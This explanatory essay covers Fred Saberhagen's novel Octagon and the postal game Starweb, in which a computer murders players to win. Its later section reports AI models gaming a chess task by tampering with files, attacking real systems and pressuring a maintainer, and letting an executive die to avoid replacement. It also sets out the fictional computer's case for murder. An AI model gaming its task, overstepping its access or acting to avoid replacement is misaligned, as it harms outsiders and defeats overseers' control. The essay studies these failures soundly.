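# Fred Saberhagen's Octagon (1981): a computer that kills to win a game

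## Fred Saberhagen, Starweb and how the novel came about

*Octagon* is a science fiction thriller by the American writer Fred Saberhagen, which Ace Books published in 1981. Its characters play Starweb, a real game of space conquest that a company in Arizona ran by post. Players begin to die, and the killer turns out to be a computer trying to win the game.

### Saberhagen and the Berserkers

Saberhagen (1930–2007) came to fiction from technical work. The author's note in his late novel *Rogue Berserker* lists service in the US Air Force, a civilian job as an electronics technician, and work writing and editing articles on science and technology for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred* dates the Britannica job to 1967–1973 and credits him with Britannica's original entry on science fiction. His first published story appeared in *Galaxy* magazine in February 1961,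 when he was thirty. He played chess well, edited an anthology of chess stories with his wife, Joan, and at one point ran a small computer game company with her. Yet he told the interviewer Ken Rand that he was a technophobe "off and on", and Rand's *Simply Fred Saberhagen* (1997) adds that Saberhagen once owned a computer that scrambled his paragraphs.

Readers knew Saberhagen mainly for the Berserkers, the life-destroying machines of a long series of stories and novels. A Berserker is usually an enormous automated warship. In Saberhagen's background story, two living races were at war, and one of them built a machine to cross the enemy's territory and kill everything there. Its makers could not switch it off when the time came, and it destroyed both sides and went on across the galaxy. Saberhagen did not claim to have had the idea first. He pointed to Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense",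 which SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* also lists as a precursor and dates to 1948. The premise resembles that of *Octagon* in that the machine keeps carrying out its instruction long after anyone wants the result.

### A computer made of boxes and beads

In *The Berserker Story*, Saberhagen (1977) recalled that the first Berserker story began in his Chicago apartment in the early summer of 1962 with what he thought was an excellent idea: a working checkers-playing computer made from only a board, a few small boxes and a stock of coloured beads. He had plotted the story and written a good part of it before he noticed that it had no villain. He then added the Berserker in a new opening paragraph, as a vast, lifeless fortress "set by its long-dead masters to destroy anything that lived", and carried on writing.

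Saberhagen called the story "To Move and Win". Frederik Pohl bought it for the magazine *If*, paid him $50, renamed it "Fortress Ship" and ran it in January 1963. In his acceptance note, Pohl was more enthusiastic about the ship than about the rest of the story, since he saw more colour and drama in the machine than in the checkers. He asked for more Berserkers, and by 1977 Saberhagen counted eighteen stories. In a second essay, *The Berserker Series*, Saberhagen (1980) again put the game-playing computer first and described the killing machine as something that burst into a plot already waiting for it.

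Saberhagen's (1963) story, better known under its later title *Without a Thought*, puts a pilot named Del Murray in a one-man ship, holding a Berserker at bay until help arrives. The Berserker has a beam that robs any brain, human or electronic, of the ability to plan. To test whether the beam is working, it challenges Del to repeated games of simplified checkers by radio. If the moves show that no working mind is choosing them, the Berserker will attack. Del's only helper is Newton, a trained alien animal that can match a picture to a control panel but cannot learn a game.

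Del first plans a set of cards, each with an arrow showing the best move in a position that Newton might face. But Newton would then make the same move in the same position every time, whereas a person makes mistakes, changes strategy and improves. Del therefore builds something that improves too. He prepares a couple of hundred small boxes. Each lid shows one position, with a different coloured arrow for each move open to Del's side, and each box starts with six beads in each of its arrows' colours. Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking, makes the move of that colour and leaves the bead out until the game ends. After a loss, he throws away every bead he drew. After any other result, the beads presumably go back.

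A box with three possible moves starts with eighteen beads, six per colour, so each move has a one in three chance. A loss removes one bead for the move Newton made, and its chance falls to 5/17, about 29 per cent. Six losses remove the move altogether. A sound move also loses a bead when a later blunder loses the game, but with six beads it can survive some of these losses, while a move that always leads to defeat loses a bead every time. In the story Newton loses the first four games, then begins to draw some, and the match ends in a long run of draws. The rule should produce this result, because defeats remove beads and victories add none, so the boxes learn only to avoid losing.

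The method also works outside fiction. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built a machine from 304 matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses in much the same way, except that it also strengthened moves that led to wins. Saberhagen names no source for his version in either essay, and Del says only that the basic idea is a couple of centuries old. Eighteen years before *Octagon*, Saberhagen had put a game-playing computer and a killing machine in the same story, though on opposite sides.

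### Games by post

In a play-by-mail game, players post written orders to a company, which works out the turn and posts back the results. People had played chess by mail for centuries, and they began playing the board game *Diplomacy* that way in 1963. Rick Loomis turned the practice into a business. According to EN World's *Flying Buffalo's Legacy*, which is largely in his own words, Loomis had invented a war game in high school in which players could not see one another's movements. The game needed a referee who could see everything, and because nobody else wanted the job, Loomis hardly ever got to play.

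While Loomis was serving in the army in Hawaii, his friend Steve MacGregor wrote a program to referee the game, and they rented time on a nearby CDC 3300 computer to run it. This made the game computer-moderated, meaning that a program instead of a human referee worked out the results of players' orders. The program freed Loomis to play and let everyone move at the same time. The game, Nuclear Destruction, started in 1970 and soon had over 200 players. Loomis's company, Flying Buffalo, incorporated in 1972 and by 1974 was advertising the services of a "fair and impartial" Raytheon 704 computer.

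Starweb was its second game, and Loomis designed it after a survey showed demand for a game set in space. The usual launch date is 1975, but SF Encyclopedia's *Starweb* and Vintage RPG's *Starweb (1991)* both give 1976. It was certainly running by April 1977, when Jay Reese reviewed it in *The Space Gamer*. Reese had nearly given up on the game, but wrote that "by turn eight I was hooked", a line Mosteller reprints in *Issue 34* of the newsletter *PBM Chaos*.

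### One turn of Starweb

In Starweb, fifteen players each start with one homeworld in a web of 255 worlds (Zachary 2021, *An Introduction to Play-by-Mail Gaming*; Cult of the New, *Play By Email Week*). Vintage RPG's count of "over 200" worlds to take is consistent with this, since 240 remain after excluding the homeworlds.

Each turn begins with a printout in the post. In the late 1970s it came on yellow teletype paper, according to a former player quoted on a mailing list by Bob (2007), who later owned Flying Buffalo's Raytheon computer. For each of the player's ships and planets, the printout lists the neighbouring worlds and any enemy forces at or passing that point. Players receive no map, so they draw their own from these lists, adding a little each turn.

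The players then talk by letter or telephone, and the company takes no part. They trade maps, agree on borders and plan joint attacks. In a 1983 article for Steve Jackson Games' magazine *Space Gamer*, W.G. Armintrout described betraying a first-time player, code-named ZERD, who used to ring him up and chat about her college chemistry courses. He offered her a safe corridor through his worlds to attack a common neighbour, and gave her a fleet. Once her forces had gone too far to turn back, he and his allies seized all her worlds except the homeworld, which she blew up before they could take it. She took it well, and used her remaining fleets to fight the neighbour alongside him. The reviewer at Cult of the New found that most later games settled early into two or three large teams, because allies must share so much information that betrayal is ruinous, and a known traitor finds no partners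 afterwards.

After bargaining, the player writes the turn's orders in a short code that the program can read. A large empire needs about 70 orders, and the Cult of the New reviewer, who could spend hours planning a turn, summed up the common complaint as "Spreadsheet: The Game". The player sends the order sheet to Flying Buffalo before the deadline, and staff enter it into the computer. The program then processes all the players' orders and prints each player a new report. SF Encyclopedia notes that, unlike some postal role-playing games, Starweb has no special instructions for a human moderator to interpret. Turns were commonly two weeks apart, though around 1980 some took three or four.

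A person need not write the orders in this cycle. In 1980 Flying Buffalo offered a version of Starweb in which customers' own programs played one another, with no human help allowed. Saberhagen did not mention this version to Rand, and it may not have influenced the novel, but a computer playing Starweb was not far-fetched in 1981.

### Points, roles and the hidden total

Each player takes one of six roles, which earn points in different ways. In the novel, a beginner named Carl Tartaglia has picked the Empire Builder, who gains points by owning worlds, factories and population. The role reminds him a little too much of his day job selling housewares. He also thinks of trying a Mad Scientist, which is not a role in the real game. Merchants score by hauling raw materials to other players' factories. An Apostle spreads a religion, and earns five points a turn for each world controlled and one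 for every ten converts. The Artifact Collector hunts for ancient devices scattered across the web. An ordinary one earns five points a turn and the Treasure of Polaris twenty, but the holder of the Radioactive Isotope loses thirty. Pirates depend on seizing what others have built. The Berserker gains points by killing planetary populations, and may bomb its own or its allies' worlds to do so.

The game ends when a player reaches a set number of points, but no player knows the number. Vintage RPG describes rules from about 1991 in which every player writes a figure on the starting sheet and Flying Buffalo takes the average, which lies between 1,000 and 10,000. With fifteen players, one person's choice can shift the result by at most 600 points. The choice is partly tactical, since Merchants and Pirates do better in short games, while Apostles and Empire Builders need time. SF Encyclopedia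 says the game runs for a specified number of turns, which does not match these rules.

The player A.D. Young estimated in 1983 that an average game ended on turn 22, at about 7,500 points. Tartaglia's game, twenty turns in with no end in sight, is therefore of normal length. Scores can also rise fast. Armintrout once allied with a Merchant who was making 740 points a turn by turn 14, enough to reach Young's average winning total in about ten turns.

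The limit of fifteen players may have come from the company's hardware rather than a design choice. A report that goes back to a 2003 article in *Flagship*, a magazine for the hobby, attributes it to the company's computer, which had only 16 kilobytes of memory. But in the same mailing-list exchange that Bob quotes, Flying Buffalo's own history gives the Raytheon 704 "4K". The company changed computers several times, so the two figures may belong to different machines or different years. The explanation is plausible but not settled.

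### How the game took from the stories, and the novel from the game

Flying Buffalo used the name Berserker before it had Saberhagen's agreement. Saberhagen told Rand that he heard an Arizona company had put his machines into a space war game, wrote to it, and got it to state that the term appeared with his permission. He did not expect money and thought the publicity would help him. SF Encyclopedia calls the role "licenced" from his series, which is fair if the word means permission rather than a paid contract. The company also offered him a free game, which he accepted. He had some fun and found that Starweb could take up endless time and energy.

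Having learned how such games went, Saberhagen used this one in a book. The title is the code name of a fictional player. As Saberhagen remembered it, code names in the real game could have about six letters, so he chose a longer word that no real player could be using. The code names in Armintrout's anecdotes, including BAKUFU, GREGOR, SPARTA and DENARK, all have six letters or fewer, which supports his account. Flying Buffalo later changed its computers and allowed longer names, and Saberhagen believed in 1997 that the company was still reserving "Octagon" for him in case he came back.

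### Editions

Ace published the novel as a paperback in July 1981, according to FictionDB's *Octagon*. It had 272 pages and cost $2.75. Author Wars' *Octagon* lists a 1985 British edition from Penguin with the same page count. Baen reissued the book in the United States with a cover by Tom Kidd. FictionDB dates the Baen paperback to April 1990, but the copyright page, as Author Wars transcribes it, reads "First Baen printing, September 1987", and Worlds Without End's *Octagon* also gives 1987. JSS Literary Productions published the e-book in April 2015.

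## The plot and the computer's part in the murders

The novel opens with Carl Tartaglia, the beginner who sells housewares, wondering which role to take in his next game of Starweb. He is enjoying the game so much that he expects to play again and again. He might be a Pirate next time. The Artifact Collector also tempts him, but it lacks the extra ability he thinks a successful character needs. He has never considered the Merchant, because he does enough selling at work, and he rules out the Berserker, which he finds repulsive "even if it was all in fun, only a game".

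Then players start to die. Ace's back cover for the first edition introduces the main character, Alex Barrow, under the line "NICE GUYS FINISH DEAD!" His uncle, Robert (Bob) Gregory, drafts him into the affair, and Barrow is not entirely willing. Gregory may be the only man with any idea of what is happening, but he cannot tell anyone what he suspects, because if he is right, he is the murderer.

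Gregory's fear is odd, since a man normally knows whether he has killed someone. It makes more sense if he suspects that something he built or started is doing the killing. The Ace text does not state this, so it is only a guess.

Suspicion falls on a player code-named Octagon. A Goodreads reviewer, Wayne, wrote in 2018 that the deaths occur in one particular game of Starweb and that Octagon seems to be at the centre of them. According to SF Encyclopedia, an adolescent player has broken into a supercomputer to get help with his moves. He then discovers that the computer has chosen murdering the other players as the best strategy and has already begun.

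The climax has perhaps 30 pages of action in a 272-page paperback, according to another Goodreads reviewer in 2022, who found very little resolution afterwards. A third, Matt, wrote in 2024 that everything ties together suddenly. These reviewers, SF Encyclopedia and the publishers' blurbs do not describe how anyone stops the computer. They do not name the dead either, so Tartaglia's fate is also unclear.

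### What the boy asked for

According to SF Encyclopedia, the boy did not build the computer and has no right to use it. He asks it to help plot his moves. The computer adds the murders to the plan without his orders, and he learns of them only after they have started.

The entry does not say who built the machine. The only candidates are the "two top scientists" who created Starweb, according to a blurb that the bookseller Angus & Robertson (1987) attaches to the Baen edition. Rick Loomis designed the real game, so these scientists must be fictional. Gregory could be one of them, which would explain his fear. The blurb's writer may also have confused the game with the computer, since two top scientists sound more like the makers of a supercomputer than of a postal game.

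Accounts differ on how the computer goes from playing the game to committing murder. SF Encyclopedia describes the killing as a choice of strategy, as does the Goodreads reviewer Foxtower, who wrote in 2012 that Saberhagen's computer finds killing its opponents "the only sure way to win". On this reading, the computer can distinguish the player from the player's fleet, and attacks the player because that works better.

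The blurb listed with Saberhagen's 1985 British edition says that one player, Octagon, "seems to have confused" the game with real life. Similarly, in the Baen blurb, the computer believes that Barrow and his friends are enemies. A computer with this confusion would not be choosing murder over ordinary play, because it would see both as acts in the same war.

The first reading is more likely because the encyclopedia entry gives away the solution, whereas the 1985 blurb had to advertise a mystery without revealing that the killer was a computer. The phrase "seems to have confused" is convenient for that. Both readings could also be partly true, if the computer calculates well but does not recognize that a death outside the game matters more than a loss inside it.

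### How the computer reaches its victims

The 1985 blurb describes the players as "scattered across the continent", so the computer must find them and kill at a distance. None of the accounts explains how it finds them. Starweb was played by post, so a machine with access to the boy's correspondence or the company's files could have learned the players' addresses, but there is no evidence that Saberhagen used either route.

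The evidence on its weapons is a little better. Foxtower describes an artificial intelligence "networking with the real world", which implies that it acts through other equipment. Four possible means come up in descriptions of the book:

- **Altered records.** Greg Costikyan, reviewing the novel in the magazine *Ares* in November 1981, gave its theme as the power of a clever programmer to manipulate records and programs. This puts tampering with records in the story, but Costikyan credits it to a programmer, and does not mention which records change or whether anyone dies as a result.
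- **Remotely controlled machines.** The Goodreads reviewer Kaz listed these in 2024 among the things that Saberhagen correctly foresaw. Kaz does not say what they do in the plot. They are the most obvious way for a computer to hurt someone in another city.
- **Vehicles.** Kaz also lists self-driving cars. A car under a computer's control could be a murder weapon, but it could equally be part of the novel's near-future setting.
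- **The robot.** The University at Buffalo's library catalogues Larry Kresek's cover for Saberhagen's Ace edition under wheelchairs, robots and firearms. It also records the line "Portions of your murder have been prerecorded…", a play on a notice familiar from American broadcasting.

The cover suggests that a robot threatens or shoots somebody, and perhaps that one character uses a wheelchair. Paperback covers of the period did not always follow the text closely, so this one is weak evidence for any particular scene. Wayne had hoped for more mayhem and found the book "pretty sedate", which suggests that robot attacks are not constant.

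### Which computer kills

The murderer could be either the computer that runs Starweb or one that helps a player decide what orders to send. SF Encyclopedia's summary suggests the second, because the boy asks the supercomputer for advice on his moves.

The claim that the game's own computer has turned on its customers rests on the Baen blurb. The fuller version on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, calls Starweb the "home" of a vast computer intelligence named OCTAGON. That could mean that OCTAGON works out the turns, or only that it takes part in the game. The same listing calls Octagon a player, one who is out for blood "even though he doesn't have any".

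Other publishers distinguished the player from the game. The description of Saberhagen's 2015 e-book begins "Octagon: a player" and then introduces Starweb separately, as a computer-moderated game. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that Octagon is the boy's code name in the game, and that it has passed to the computer that plans his moves. None of the accounts states this outright, but it would explain why Octagon is a player in some descriptions and an artificial intelligence in others.

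The motive also makes more sense for a computer advising a player than for the one running the game. The computer running the game has no empire or score of its own, so it gains nothing when a player dies. If it did want one side to win, it could mail out false results. A computer advising one player can't do that, and it has a reason to kill that player's opponents.

The size of the machine is a weaker clue. Flying Buffalo's real computer in the 1970s had too little memory for anyone to call it a supercomputer, but Saberhagen could have given his fictional company a more powerful one. The boy could in principle have broken into the same machine that ran the game, which would make both descriptions correct. Judging by the summaries, though, the killer is most probably a computer helping one player to win.

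## Whether murder follows from the goal of winning

Literal goal pursuit means achieving a stated objective in a way that the person who set it never intended. When an AI system does this, researchers now call it specification gaming, because the system does the task as specified but doesn't achieve its purpose. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat never finished the race, but it outscored human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets as they reappeared. *Octagon* looks like an extreme case, but whether it is one depends on why its computer kills.

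### Confusion, indifference or malice

The PaperBackSwap blurb for Saberhagen's novel suggests that the computer confuses the game with the real world. If so, the fault lies in its understanding of the world, and its goal of winning could be harmless.

Confusion between the game and reality explains the killings badly. Orders in Starweb move fleets, haul cargo and seize worlds, but none kills a player, so a computer that took the web for the real universe would keep writing orders for its fleets. To attack somebody in another city, it has to know that a living person is behind the code name, which is what it has supposedly failed to understand.

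The computer may instead know the difference between the game and reality but have an objective that gives no weight to lives. A rival would then be an obstacle, and killing would be one way to remove it. This is the only explanation in which the computer murders because it pursues its goal literally.

Alternatively, a person may be using the computer to kill, which would explain Gregory's fear in the description on Saberhagen's website. But the boy did not order the murders, and if Gregory built the machine, he would be guilty of carelessness rather than malice. None of the summaries names a person who wants the players dead.

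The plot therefore supports indifference, with one complication. The boy asked for help plotting his moves in Starweb, and murder is not one of the game's moves. An assistant that took his request literally would have produced a list of orders and stopped. The computer must have inferred that he wanted to win and pursued that goal without the limits he took for granted.

### The computer's argument

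In steps, the argument for murder runs like this:

1. Only winning counts.
2. The deaths of rivals help the computer to win.
3. The computer can act outside the game.
4. Nothing forbids it to do so.
5. Therefore it should kill its rivals.

The premises make murder useful and permissible, but they don't quite show that it is the best strategy, because the best strategy also has to beat every alternative. If murder is the only sure way to win, as stated in Foxtower's review of Saberhagen's novel, then no alternative is reliable.

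SF Encyclopedia gives no reason for its comment that the computer reaches its decision "not very credibly". If the objection is that no computer would kill to win a game, it is weak. A program gives weight to lives only if somebody builds or trains that into it, and a program for planning Starweb moves would not need that.

A better objection is that murder is poor strategy. Starweb has only fifteen players, and several deaths among them would eventually lead the police to the game. If the company then stopped the game, nobody would win, and a computer whose only objective was to win would have failed.

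Saberhagen could answer that the computer understood Starweb but did not foresee an investigation. This is possible, but it would be odd for a machine that knew enough about the world to find and kill people across a continent not to know that murders attract attention. He could also answer that the computer expected the deaths to pass for accidents, which would fit the tampering with records that Costikyan mentions.

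### What a dead rival is worth

The first player to reach a certain score wins Starweb, so a player can win with all fourteen rivals alive. Killing a rival scores nothing and helps only if it slows down someone who would otherwise have finished first.

Suppose the winning total is Young's average of 7,500 points. After turn 14, Octagon has 3,000 points and gains 450 a turn, so it needs ten more turns and finishes on turn 24. One rival has 3,500 points and gains 500 a turn, so it needs eight more turns and finishes on turn 22. To win outright, Octagon has to delay this rival by at least three turns, since a delay of two would produce a tie.

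Whether a death does this depends partly on the rival's role. A Merchant needs written orders to haul goods, so the income more or less stops when the player dies and nobody writes them. An Apostle with 60 worlds and 2,000 converts keeps earning 500 points a turn without new orders, 300 from the worlds and 200 from the converts. That Apostle still wins on turn 22 after the player's death, unless the company suspends the position or the neighbours invade.

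Whether murder helps Octagon win also depends on what the company does with the empty seat. Vintage RPG and SF Encyclopedia describe the rules but do not cover players who drop out, so Flying Buffalo's practice is unclear. Organisers of postal *Diplomacy* commonly brought in standby players. If Flying Buffalo did the same, and an equally good replacement took over the Merchant after one missed turn, the position would finish on turn 23, still ahead of Octagon. At one missed turn per death, the computer would need three deaths in that seat to finish ahead of the Merchant.

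But a replacement would probably play worse, because the dead player's friendships, and perhaps the maps, would be gone. If the position advanced at half its old speed, it would not finish until turn 31.

| What happens to the rival | Rival reaches 7,500 | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Turn 22 | Rival |
| Merchant dies, seat stays empty | Never | Octagon, turn 24 |
| Apostle dies, seat stays empty | Turn 22 | Rival |
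| Merchant dies, equally good replacement | Turn 23 | Rival |
| Merchant dies, replacement at half speed | Turn 31 | Octagon, turn 24 |
| Merchant lives but loses a major ally | Turn 26 | Octagon, turn 24 |

The last row uses the delay of the real Merchant with 740 points a turn. That player still won after an ally ended their partnership, but four turns late. The same delay would be enough for Octagon, so a persuasive letter to the Merchant's ally might achieve as much as a murder.

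The hidden total makes planning harder still. If the total is 4,000, the rival wins on turn 15, and the computer has one turn to arrange a death. Killing the leader may also just let the second-place player win.

A rival's death sometimes helps, but in the real Starweb it is far from a sure way to win. It would help more in a later variant that has no points and ends when one player owns over half the map, because capturing the dead rival's undefended territory would count directly toward winning. Saberhagen was free to change the rules for his fictional game and could have made murder more useful.

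### Winning as the only thing that counts

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines with this kind of objective two decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he started from checkers programs that could learn to beat the people who wrote them. He expected that armies might use similar machines to decide when to fight a nuclear war.

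Such a machine would have no long record of real nuclear wars to learn from, so it would have to practise on war games, and somebody would have to write rules for deciding who had won. Wiener warned that if those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the country's survival.

Wiener's war game is a bad model of a real war, so its points measure the wrong thing. In *Octagon*, the points do measure something the boy wants, which is to win at Starweb, but the objective leaves out everything he presumably cares about more.

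In the month that Ace published *Octagon*, a real program helped win a contest between imaginary space fleets. Metz's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* describes several hundred people playing Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron in a banquet hall in San Mateo, California, over the July 4th weekend of 1981. Each player had a rulebook of several volumes and an imaginary trillion dollars to spend on warships. The winner of each match advanced until one fleet remained.

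That fleet belonged to the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who had designed it with Eurisko, a program that invented and tested rules of thumb. Eurisko simulated thousands of battles, while Lenat looked through the results and steered the search. Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them slow, small and heavily armoured, while most entrants brought a couple of dozen large ones. He later gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40.

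The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again. Eurisko's plan now included destroying its own damaged ships, because they slowed the rest of the fleet. The game did not include crews, whose lives a human admiral might have considered.

Eurisko shows that a program searching only for wins can find strategies that people overlook or would dislike. This supports the premise that only winning counts, but not the premises about acting outside the game. Eurisko could only propose fleets, Lenat decided which to enter, and the fleets were legal.

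### Leaving the game

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models played through a command line, which also gave them access to the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its runs, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, without any hint to do so. Older models such as GPT-4o tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

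In one run, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". That is almost by definition literal goal pursuit, and the objective was the same as in *Octagon*. The models acted outside the chess game, but only on the computer the researchers had given them, and their opponent was a program. In most runs, even o1-preview did not try to cheat.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic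 concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were acting on real systems and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

Incidents like these were rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. But these totals include many runs in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so they do not show how often a model attacks when it has the opportunity.

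According to the blurb, Octagon mistakes a game for the real world. The Claude models made the opposite mistake, treating the real world as something like a game, and their instructions encouraged this. Confusion doesn't explain the novel's murders well, but it could plausibly cause real machines to do harm.

### When the model hears that the target is real

Confusion is a less plausible explanation for what happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its staff had challenged models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They gave the models internet access on purpose and switched some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual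 data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to one model, Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 attempts (21 per cent). If both organisations are counting the same runs, the other models account for one such run in 79 attempts. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

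To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulated copy of the original environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. Yet AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

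The target in the replay was not real, whatever the researchers told the model, and a model that suspected this could have disregarded what they said. The unchanged attack rate would then be weak evidence of how the model treats people it believes are real. This problem is hard to avoid. The model's answers to the direct questions partly address it, but a model can answer a question about a scenario without believing the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

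Before the replay came out, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the year's incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two faults can work together, since a model may conclude that its victims are not real because this lets it finish the task. Saberhagen's computer could be confused in the same way, in which case confusion and indifference could both help explain why it kills.

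### What forbids killing

The rules of Starweb presumably do not mention murder, and neither do the rules of chess. The law, conscience and the wish to play again keep human players from killing their opponents, but these restraints come from outside the game. The premise that nothing forbids murder is therefore a claim about the computer, which has none of them. A ban on killing would only partly solve the problem, since the computer could still use forged records to have a rival arrested just before a deadline.

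Developers had trained the real models of 2026 to avoid harm, and Mythos 5 could often recognise harm when the researchers asked about it, but it attacked anyway. This suggests that a model can have a restraint that fails to stop it from harmfully pursuing its task. That fault is more complicated than the one in the computer's argument, which includes no restraint at all.

The chess study and the 2026 incidents support the premises that a machine may put its task above other concerns and act outside the limits of a test. They don't show whether a rival's death helps a player win a game. None of them involved physical harm either, and a model that will attack a stranger's software may still refuse to injure a person.

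A 2025 experiment involved something closer to killing. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company, where an executive who planned to replace it was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The model could cancel the emergency alert that would bring help, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived. The models' motive also differed from Octagon's, since they faced replacement by a system with other goals and had no game to win.

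## What reviewers and readers made of the book

The press treated *Octagon* more as a good mystery or thriller than as a warning about computers. Six press reviews are on record, two American and four British. Most comments that call the book a prediction about AI came decades later, from readers online.

### A games magazine and a clever programmer

Saberhagen's novel went on sale in July 1981, and the first review appeared in the November issue of *Ares*, an American science fiction and fantasy magazine that included a complete game with each issue. The reviewer was Greg Costikyan, a game designer. He thought the book was "a good mystery novel" with an interesting theme, which was that a clever programmer could manipulate records and programs "to his own ends".

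In Costikyan's description, a person is the danger and the computer is the tool. SF Encyclopedia's summary is almost the reverse, with the computer thinking of the murders. Costikyan may have been protecting the ending, because describing the theme as a computer with its own goal would have given away the killer. But the boy does break into a supercomputer, and much of the book may well concern people tampering with records.

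In 1981, people using computers to commit crimes were a more familiar worry than computers committing crimes themselves. The American insurer Equity Funding had collapsed in 1973 after staff used its computers to help invent tens of thousands of policyholders, and the case was still a standard example of computer crime years later. A reader who knew of the case could easily have found the altered records the most plausible part of the plot.

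An EN World forum contributor who reviewed the magazine issue by issue in *[Let's Read] ARES Magazine* also picked out the manipulation of records, and thought it would be even more frightening in the internet age. This only weakly supports Costikyan's reading, because the contributor was summarising the review and may not have read the novel.

According to the same thread, Costikyan's column covered eight books, three of which involved games. Besides *Octagon*, these were *Dream Park* by Larry Niven and Steven Barnes, another 1981 murder mystery set around a game, which people act out in a high-tech theme park, and Marion Zimmer Bradley's *The House Between Worlds*, whose characters play role-playing games. The other five included a novel about a future world war and a comedy about quantum mechanics, so *Ares* did not review only books with a game in the plot, though having one probably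 helped.

Starweb was a familiar name in the gaming press. Issue 57 of *Space Gamer* had a regular column of play-by-mail news, and its reviewer introduced Flying Buffalo as the "hoary old pioneer" of the business and the creator of Starweb. For these readers, the novel was about a company whose advertisements they had seen and perhaps a game they had played. Readers of general science fiction had less reason to know of Starweb, but the book reached them too. Tom Easton reviewed it in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in March 1982.

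### The British reviews of 1985

*Octagon* got a second round of reviews in 1985, when Penguin published it in Britain at £2.50. One copy still has the publisher's review slip inside, so Penguin was sending the book to reviewers. At least three British magazines covered it that year.

Dave Langford reviewed *Octagon* in the August issue of *White Dwarf*, Games Workshop's magazine. He called it a pleasant thriller in which players die "not by strategy but by assassination", and added, "I recommend this technique to Diplomacy addicts." *White Dwarf* readers would have understood the joke, since *Diplomacy* is a game of making and breaking alliances and its players are notorious for holding grudges. Langford thought the villain's identity was obvious long before Saberhagen revealed it, but still found the story "quite tense". He also described Starweb as a role-playing game, which is only loosely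 right, since its roles mainly determine how players score.

*The Complete Critical Assembly* (2015) collects 101 columns that Langford wrote on science fiction and fantasy for three British games magazines between 1983 and 1992. The columns were not limited to books about games, so he might have reviewed *Octagon* even without Starweb in it, though his joke about the book relied on the game.

The other two magazines belonged to the British Science Fiction Association. Martyn Taylor reviewed the novel in *Paperback Inferno* in August 1985, alongside Saberhagen's first Berserker collection, and Tom A. Jones reviewed it in issue 127 of *Vector*.

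The three reviews appeared at about the same time more because of the British edition than because of any sudden enthusiasm for the book, which was already four years old. *Paperback Inferno* existed to review paperbacks, so a new one from Penguin was an obvious candidate. The reviewers also belonged to a small circle. Langford had another review in the same issue of *Paperback Inferno*, and both Taylor and Jones had written for the previous issue of *Vector*, dated June/July 1985.

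The *Manchester Evening News*, which had a more general readership, called *Octagon* "a clever SF whodunnit". Its reviewer found the culprit "soon apparent" but said this "doesn't spoil the fun". Saberhagen's website quotes the review without a date, though it probably also comes from 1985, when the book had a British publisher to promote it. Authors tend to choose flattering extracts for their websites, so the rest of the review may have been less favourable, although this extract does include one criticism.

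### Why the culprit was easy to guess

Langford and the Manchester reviewer did not name the culprit, so they could have meant the player called Octagon, the computer behind him, or a person. If they meant the computer, they had plenty of help identifying it.

Saberhagen's name was a clue to the solution, since he had been writing about killing machines for more than twenty years. One of the publishers' blurbs gave away more, describing Octagon as having "machinelike precision and mechanical ruthlessness", along with the joke about his lack of blood. FictionDB reproduces the blurb without linking it to a particular edition, but anyone who read it in a bookshop would have had a fair idea of the solution before buying the book.

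The film *WarGames* (1983) may also have made the answer easier to guess. In it, a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps trying to win and prepares to launch real missiles. Costikyan wrote before the film came out, while the British reviewers wrote two years after it. By then, the combination of a boy, a supercomputer and a game with real consequences was familiar. There is no direct evidence that either British reviewer had the film in mind.

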